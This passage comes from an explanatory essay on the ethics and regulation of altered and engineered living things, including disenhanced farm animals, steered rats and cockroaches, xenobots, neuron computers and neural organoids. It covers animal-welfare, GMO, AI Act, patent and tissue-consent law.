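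They also compare disenhancement to lobotomy, an operation on the front of the brain that doctors performed on about 60,000 Americans between 1936 and 1956. It sometimes calmed patients but badly damaged their other abilities. The comparison fits surgery on an existing animal, but it doesn't fit an animal born into a line that lacks an ability, because that animal never lost anything it had used and valued, as a lobotomy patient did.

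The non-identity problem weakens the usual claims on both sides. Because a hen bred to be blind would not otherwise have existed, critics can't easily say that breeding her that way harms her, and defenders can't say that it benefits her. Impersonal reasons still apply. Suppose a sighted hen in a crowded barn has a life of −5, a blind hen there has a life of −2, and a sighted hen with plenty of space has a life of +4. Replacing sighted hens with blind ones would be an improvement, but giving hens more space would be a bigger one. A life of −2 is still not worth living, and Palmer accepts that creating such a life harms the one who has it, so the producer couldn't excuse it by saying that the hen would otherwise not exist.

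Much of the disagreement is therefore about which alternatives are realistic. Murphy and Kabasenche report that Shriver supports disenhancement partly because he doubts that the industry will soon do anything else significant for animals. They reply that changes to farms can work, citing Temple Grandin, who reduced panic among cattle at slaughterhouses by designing curved chutes with solid walls that kept the animals from seeing what was ahead. According to The Rumpus' *Livestock Without Pain* (2009), Singer objects that cruelty isn't the only thing wrong with intensive farming. That is a reason to oppose the industry, but it doesn't show that the animals in it should go on suffering in the meantime.

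Murphy and Kabasenche answer the non-identity problem by judging the people involved. A producer who will reduce suffering only if output stays the same is not acting mainly for the animals, and may deserve criticism for that. But if a kind producer and a greedy one bred identical hens and kept them in the same way, the hens' lives would be no different. A bad motive is better evidence that the producer will treat the hens badly later than that creating them was wrong.

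### The objection from mastery

In a 2007 book on human enhancement, the political philosopher Michael Sandel also criticised an attitude, the "drive to mastery", or the wish to remake nature to suit our purposes. He thought it made people forget that their talents are not entirely their own doing. Coyne extends the objection to synthetic biology, which he thinks gives people more power over how living things develop than any other widely used biotechnology.

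For Coyne, something is "gifted" if it is given, with or without a giver, and people ought to value it. His examples include health, good fortune and life itself. People who appreciate life in this way feel at home in the world, which is harder for those who treat living things only as means to their ends. The objection is about how people should live, so it could apply even to a microbe that nobody can harm in a morally important way.

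Douglas, Powell and Savulescu reply that the attitude an act expresses plausibly depends on what the person doing it thinks. A scientist could alter bacteria while admiring them. Coyne answers that the practice of genetic engineering is itself a form of mastery, because it gives people the power to refashion living things whatever they feel about them. But if the engineer's attitude doesn't matter, it is hard to see why the practice should count against the engineer's character. A doctor who uses insulin from engineered bacteria relies on a great deal of control over those bacteria, but we can't infer from this whether the doctor is arrogant.

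The philosopher Tim Lewens points out that early geneticists already hoped to design organisms rationally, and hardly anyone condemns plant breeding. Coyne replies that people can have the same ambition but very different powers. In the seventeenth century, Francis Bacon imagined scientists making new animals to order, but he had no means of doing it. Greater power can do greater damage, which is a fair reason to treat modern techniques more carefully, but it doesn't show that using the power is a vice.

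Larrère (2010), in *Ethics and Nanotechnology*, answers Sandel differently, arguing that human enhancement is less Promethean than Pelagian. Pelagius was a theologian who taught that people could become good through their own efforts, so on this view enhancement has more to do with self-improvement than with conquering nature. But this defence does little to justify redesigning a microbe or steering a rat, because the person who chooses the change is altering another organism rather than themselves.

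Coyne admits that a good life requires some mastery over living things and that the right amount depends on circumstances, but he calls synthetic biology a strong candidate for society to give up. His emphasis on circumstances seems to support judging projects one at a time, since engineering a microbe to make a malaria drug could reflect very different priorities from engineering one as a novelty.

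Mastery also doesn't follow the line between making and altering. Coyne's reasoning implies that building a cell from simple chemicals would be the purest case of mastery. But an operator who steers a rat into a brightly lit space, which rats usually avoid, overrides the animal's wishes, whereas a cell has none. If mastery is objectionable because it treats a living thing as a mere means, the steered rat, which nobody designed, is a clearer example than the cell.

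## How law and research rules sort the cases

A scientist in the European Union needs official approval to implant electrodes in a rat's brain, but EU law requires no such approval for wiring a cockroach's antennae. This difference does not depend on how far either animal has become a device. Legislators have written separate definitions to limit suffering in laboratories, control altered genes, regulate software and reward inventors, rather than drawing a general line between living machines and modified organisms. The same dish of cells can therefore be a micro-organism under one law and part of a machine under another without contradiction.

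### Protected animals

The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) applies to "live non-human vertebrate animals" and "live cephalopods", which include octopuses and squid. It covers larvae once they feed independently, and mammal fetuses in the last third of normal development. Amendments in 2019 and 2024 did not change this definition. The 2024 amendment, listed in Norecopa's *EU Directive 2010/63/EU on the protection of animals used for scientific purposes*, deals with housing, care and methods of killing.

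Under the directive, a scientific or educational use of a protected animal is a "procedure" if it may cause at least as much pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm as a skilfully inserted needle. Using an anaesthetic doesn't exempt an experiment. Creating a genetically modified line is also a procedure if the animals may suffer to that degree. This test avoids the non-identity problem because an inspector needs to consider only the animals' condition, not whether they would otherwise have existed.

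The UK's *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986*, as amended, likewise protects "any living vertebrate other than man" and any living cephalopod. American rules are less uniform. The Animal Welfare Act (in govinfo's *Title 7—Agriculture*) covers only warm-blooded animals and excludes rats, mice and birds "bred for use in research". A separate Public Health Service policy covers "live, vertebrate animals", but mainly in work its agencies support or conduct, according to William & Mary's *IACUC Federal Regulations*.

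| Case | EU directive and UK Act | US Animal Welfare Act | US Public Health Service policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered cockroach | No | No | No |
| Steered laboratory rat | Yes | No | Yes, if the policy applies to the project |
| Xenobot | Almost certainly not | No | Probably not |
| Cultured neurons | No | No | No |

The American exclusion depends on a rat's origin. It wouldn't apply to a wild rat that someone caught and implanted with electrodes, although the electrodes would hurt it as much as they would hurt a laboratory rat. Congress Docket's *Including reptiles and fish as animals under Animal Welfare Act* summarises a bill that would add amphibians, fish and other cold-blooded animals to the Act but keep the exclusion for laboratory rats.

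Xenobots come from a vertebrate, the frog, but European law protects frog larvae only once they can feed independently. A xenobot never eats, so it would not qualify even if a court accepted that it was an animal. Feeding is a convenient sign of maturity in an ordinary tadpole, but it could be a poor guide to an engineered body, since a future xenobot might have a complex nervous system and no gut.

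Cultured neurons have no legal protection, but the animals that supply them may. The mouse neurons in DishBrain came from embryos about fifteen days into a pregnancy that lasts about twenty. At that stage, the embryos would have been protected animals in the EU or the UK. EU law doesn't class killing an animal solely for its tissue as a procedure, but it still regulates how laboratories keep and kill such animals.

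The UK Act also specifies when protection ends, treating an animal as alive until "the permanent cessation of circulation or the destruction of its brain". It is unclear how this would apply to the pig brains that Vrselja and colleagues connected to a pump. Someone could argue that circulation had not stopped permanently because the pump restarted it in the brains, or that it had because the pig's own circulation never returned.

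According to Understanding Animal Research's *Octopus*, British lawmakers added the common octopus to the list of protected animals in 1993, after considering evidence about its nervous system and capacity for pain, and added the other cephalopods in 2013. A minister can add more invertebrates by order, without a new Act of Parliament. Crabs are still not on the list. The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covers them, but it set up a committee to review how government policy affects animals' welfare and does not require scientists to get a licence to experiment on crabs.

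### Organisms and altered genes

Blackiston complained that biology has no operational definition of "organism", but EU law has one. Directive 2001/18/EC, on the release of genetically modified organisms, defines an organism as "any biological entity capable of replication or of transferring genetic material". Under the directive, an organism other than a human being is genetically modified if its genetic material has changed in a way that "does not occur naturally by mating and/or natural recombination".

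The steered rat and cockroach are organisms by this test, but they aren't genetically modified, because the wires don't change their genes. The fruit flies that jump when a laser flashes are genetically modified. So is a gene-edited mouse, since the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that the directive applies to organisms made with newer editing techniques.

Self-forming xenobots have unaltered genes, so these rules don't apply to them, whether or not gathering loose cells into piles counts as replication. That question could matter if someone added a gene to xenobots and wanted to release them into a river.

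A companion directive on laboratory work, 2009/41/EC, counts "animal and plant cells in culture" as micro-organisms. Genetically modified neurons in a dish can therefore be micro-organisms in EU law, though biologists would not normally call them that. Whether the neurons on a CL1 qualify may depend on how technicians made the stem cells, because some methods insert genes permanently and others leave the genome unchanged. The Harvard ray's modified heart cells could also fall under these rules.

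These definitions suit laws meant to contain altered genes. A modified cell's ability to spread depends on whether it can survive and multiply, and a bacterium that feels nothing may be much harder to contain than a rat.

### Machine-based systems

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as "a machine-based system" that, among other things, operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) states that "machine-based" includes "biological or organic systems so long as they provide computational capacity". The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

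On this reading, a computer containing living neurons can count as machine-based, but it must still meet the other conditions. The Doom system almost certainly does, because it includes a conventional reinforcement-learning program, and the Commission lists reinforcement learning among the techniques that make a system AI. The same would hold even if the neurons only relayed signals.

A culture that worked without any trained software would be harder to classify. The guidelines exclude systems that only follow rules written entirely by people, and nobody wrote the rules by which neurons respond. But the guidelines list techniques for building software, and it isn't clear whether changing connections in living tissue would count as one of them. A system doesn't have to keep learning after its release to qualify, so a culture that stopped learning would not be excluded for that reason alone.

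The steered rat probably isn't an AI system, even though its brain also computes. The best reason is that the definition covers systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy, and nobody designed the rat's brain. The software in its backpack could qualify separately if it chose the route by itself.

The guidelines also distinguish a system's objectives, which are "internal to the system", from its intended purpose, which is "externally oriented". This resembles the philosophers' contrast between internal and external purposes, but the Commission's "internal" objectives would be external purposes for Kant or Nicholson. A spam filter's objective might be to label messages accurately, for example, but the filter doesn't need to do so to survive.

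Classifying a neuron computer as an AI system under the AI Act would not protect its cells. The Act aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and it exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The classification also would not show that the cells feel nothing. If a laboratory used a live octopus's brain for computation, the system might count as machine-based under the Act while the octopus remained a protected animal.

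### Patents on living things

Patent law comes closest to a test of whether a living thing is an artefact. In the 1970s Ananda Chakrabarty, a scientist at General Electric, gave a bacterium extra plasmids so that it could break down several components of crude oil. American law allowed patents on any new and useful "process, machine, manufacture, or composition of matter". In *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the bacterium qualified. It held that the relevant distinction was "between products of nature, whether living or not, and human-made inventions".

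To be patentable, an organism made by people must also have features markedly different from those of natural organisms. In 2014 a US appeals court refused a patent on clones such as Dolly the sheep, because a clone had the same nuclear genes as an existing animal and the claims described no marked difference from natural sheep. In the two-route example, an assembled body that exactly matched a natural insect would probably fail this test, however much work it took to build.

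Harvard obtained an American patent covering the oncomouse in 1988. Canada's patent statute uses almost the same words as the American one, but its Supreme Court refused Harvard a patent on the mouse by five votes to four in *Harvard College v. Canada* (2002). The majority thought that "manufacture" suggested a non-living product and that "composition of matter" did not describe a mouse. They accepted that injecting a gene into a fertilised egg might count as mixing ingredients, but not that anyone had mixed the ingredients of the mouse's body. The dissenting judges thought that altering the genetic material in every cell was enough to make the mouse an inventive composition of matter.

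The majority's argument depends on distinguishing things that grow from things that are assembled, so it might not rule out a patent on a xenobot, whose makers put cells together. It would also be awkward to apply to a mouse that embryologists made by combining two embryos. The judges were also cautious because they thought Parliament should decide whether to allow patents on complex animals. The ruling had limited practical effect, because in 2004 the same court upheld a patent on modified plant genes and cells and found that a farmer had infringed it by growing the plants.

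The United States does exclude one kind of organism from patenting. Its 2011 patent reform provides that "no patent may issue on a claim directed to or encompassing a human organism". The statute doesn't define the term, but Dave Weldon, the congressman who proposed an earlier version, said it would not prevent patents on human cells, tissues or organs. The exclusion is therefore unlikely to cover the neurons on a CL1. Anthrobots are harder to classify, because anyone who calls them organisms has to explain why an organism made only of human cells is not a human organism.

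In Europe, the origin of an organoid can decide whether someone may patent it. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* (May 2026) explains that UK law permits patents on organoids from reprogrammed adult cells if they meet the usual conditions. The law excludes inventions that require the destruction of human embryos, but it is unclear whether this rules out patents on organoids from embryonic cell lines that already existed. Two organoids with the same structure and activity could therefore differ in whether they can be patented. This makes sense if the rule is meant to discourage people from destroying embryos, but it is not evidence of the organoids' moral status.

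EU patent law also takes suffering into account by barring patents on genetic changes that are likely to make animals suffer without substantial medical benefit, and on the resulting animals. But a patent generally only lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling the invention. It doesn't give the owner permission to hurt a patented mouse, just as a patent on a drug doesn't give a company permission to sell it.

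### What donors agreed to

Researchers can wrong a cell donor even if the cells feel nothing. According to a summary of *Researchers are building computers that run on brain organoids*, a July 2026 commentary in Nature, people who donate tissue for biomedical research may not know that it is being used for biocomputers. A donor might gladly support epilepsy research but object to a company renting out neurons that carry their genes.

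Undark reports that many laboratories use existing stem cell lines whose donors gave broad consent. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor, told the magazine that particularly controversial uses need "something more than just a blanket consent". DishBrain's human cell lines came from the foreskins of newborn boys, so the donors could not have consented themselves.

The Nuffield Council explains why more specific consent is difficult. Cell lines can last indefinitely, and nobody can list every future use when the donor signs a form. Tracing donors later is expensive, and some don't want to be contacted again. A donor may have a right to withdraw, but it may be too late once a laboratory has made cell lines from the tissue. The lines can't be truly anonymous, because they carry the donor's genome.

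Researchers could instead ask donors for consent again when their research takes an unexpected turn. A Chinese national ethics committee recommended this approach, known as dynamic consent, in guidelines issued in April 2025. New consent forms could also mention computing explicitly and let donors refuse it. That would be cheaper, but it wouldn't help people whose cells are already in use.

Human tissue law does not settle these cases. The UK's Human Tissue Act 2004 covers the storage and use of cells from a donor's body, but not material created outside the body. The Act therefore covers a skin sample but not the stem cells and neurons that a laboratory makes from it. German rules also depend mainly on the source of the cells. Researchers need official permission to use embryonic stem cells, which must come from lines made before May 2007, but these restrictions do not apply to reprogrammed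 adult cells.

### Guidance for research on neural tissue

The main international guidance comes from the International Society for Stem Cell Research. Its current guidelines, as the Nuffield Council quotes them, report no evidence of "issues of concern" such as consciousness or pain perception in organoids. They advise researchers to be aware of ethical issues that may arise as organoids mature or as laboratories join several together. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't specify which results should lead a committee to pause an experiment.

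China's guidelines go further. According to the Nuffield Council, which relied on an English commentary, they call for specialist ethics committees, limits on mixing human and animal cells, and several ways to monitor for signs of consciousness, including recording electrical activity. The guidelines set no numerical thresholds, so two committees could still reach different decisions about the same organoid.

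In November 2025 Sergiu Pașca, whose laboratory made the rats with human grafts, joined other scientists, ethicists and lawyers in calling for a "continuing international process to watch, and to guide" the field. Researchers also met that month at Asilomar in California. According to an account that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, much of the discussion was about where the field might set its own limits and how anyone could tell when tissue had become sentient.

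Grafting an organoid into an animal brings the work back under animal law. British guidance from 2011 sorts experiments with human material in animals into three categories. The middle category, which requires review by an expert body, includes research that might make an animal's brain function in a more "human-like" way. The guidance doesn't define "human-like". Progress Educational Trust's *Securing an ethical future for research using neural organoids* presents a recommendation to update such guidance and consider whether a graft could change an animal's capacity to suffer or feel pleasure. That would be a better test than resemblance to a human, because a graft could make a rat more prone to pain without making it more like a person.

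### Whether to fill the gap now

None of the animal laws above protects the welfare of neuron chips, organoids in a dish, xenobots, anthrobots or the Harvard ray. They don't protect the steered cockroach either, so the gap isn't limited to things that were built, but includes an altered animal. If sentience is what matters, the cockroach may be the more serious omission, since the case for feeling is stronger in a whole insect than in a small culture.

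The best reason to regulate neural tissue now is that nobody fully knows what laboratories are doing with it. In the UK, researchers don't have to register basic organoid work even with their own institution, and no national body collects the information. Local ethics committees make most of the decisions, and some of their members told the Nuffield Council that they lacked confidence in making them. Private companies may have no ethics committee. FinalSpark, which rents remote access to organoids, doesn't require customers to disclose what they plan to do.

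Delay is also politically risky. If an organoid showed signs of pain before any rules existed, legislators might hastily restrict harmless work along with harmful work. Rules discussed beforehand would probably be better.

The Nuffield Council nevertheless thinks a new statute would be premature. It argues that present organoids lack the complexity that might indicate sentience, and that laws change slowly while the science moves quickly. If Parliament wrote a definition today, it might choose the wrong feature, as the rule about independent feeding could do for an advanced xenobot. Writing a separate law for each technology could also leave out closely related ones. For example, a law that mentioned only organoids could miss flat cultures.

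Strict rules for organoids could also harm animals. In April 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration announced that it would promote organoids as an alternative to animals in drug safety testing, according to Undark. If working with an organoid required as much paperwork as working with a mouse, some researchers would have less reason to switch. Mice are much more likely to suffer than current organoids, so such rules could increase suffering overall.

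The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids Report Recommendations* calls for shared guidance that identifies possible markers of sentience. Finding one would trigger closer ethical review but would not automatically stop the research. The report also calls on institutions, including commercial ones, to log every project that develops or uses neural organoids. These measures are inexpensive and would supply information that any later law would need. But companies can ignore them, which matters most for neuron computers, which companies already sell.

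A compulsory register would deal with that weakness without requiring a licence for every dish. Ministers can extend the 1986 Act to cockroaches by order, but not to a neuron culture, because a culture is not an invertebrate animal. Parliament could also give them a similar power covering neural tissue. They could then act on new evidence without waiting for a new statute, though they would still have to decide which evidence was strong enough.
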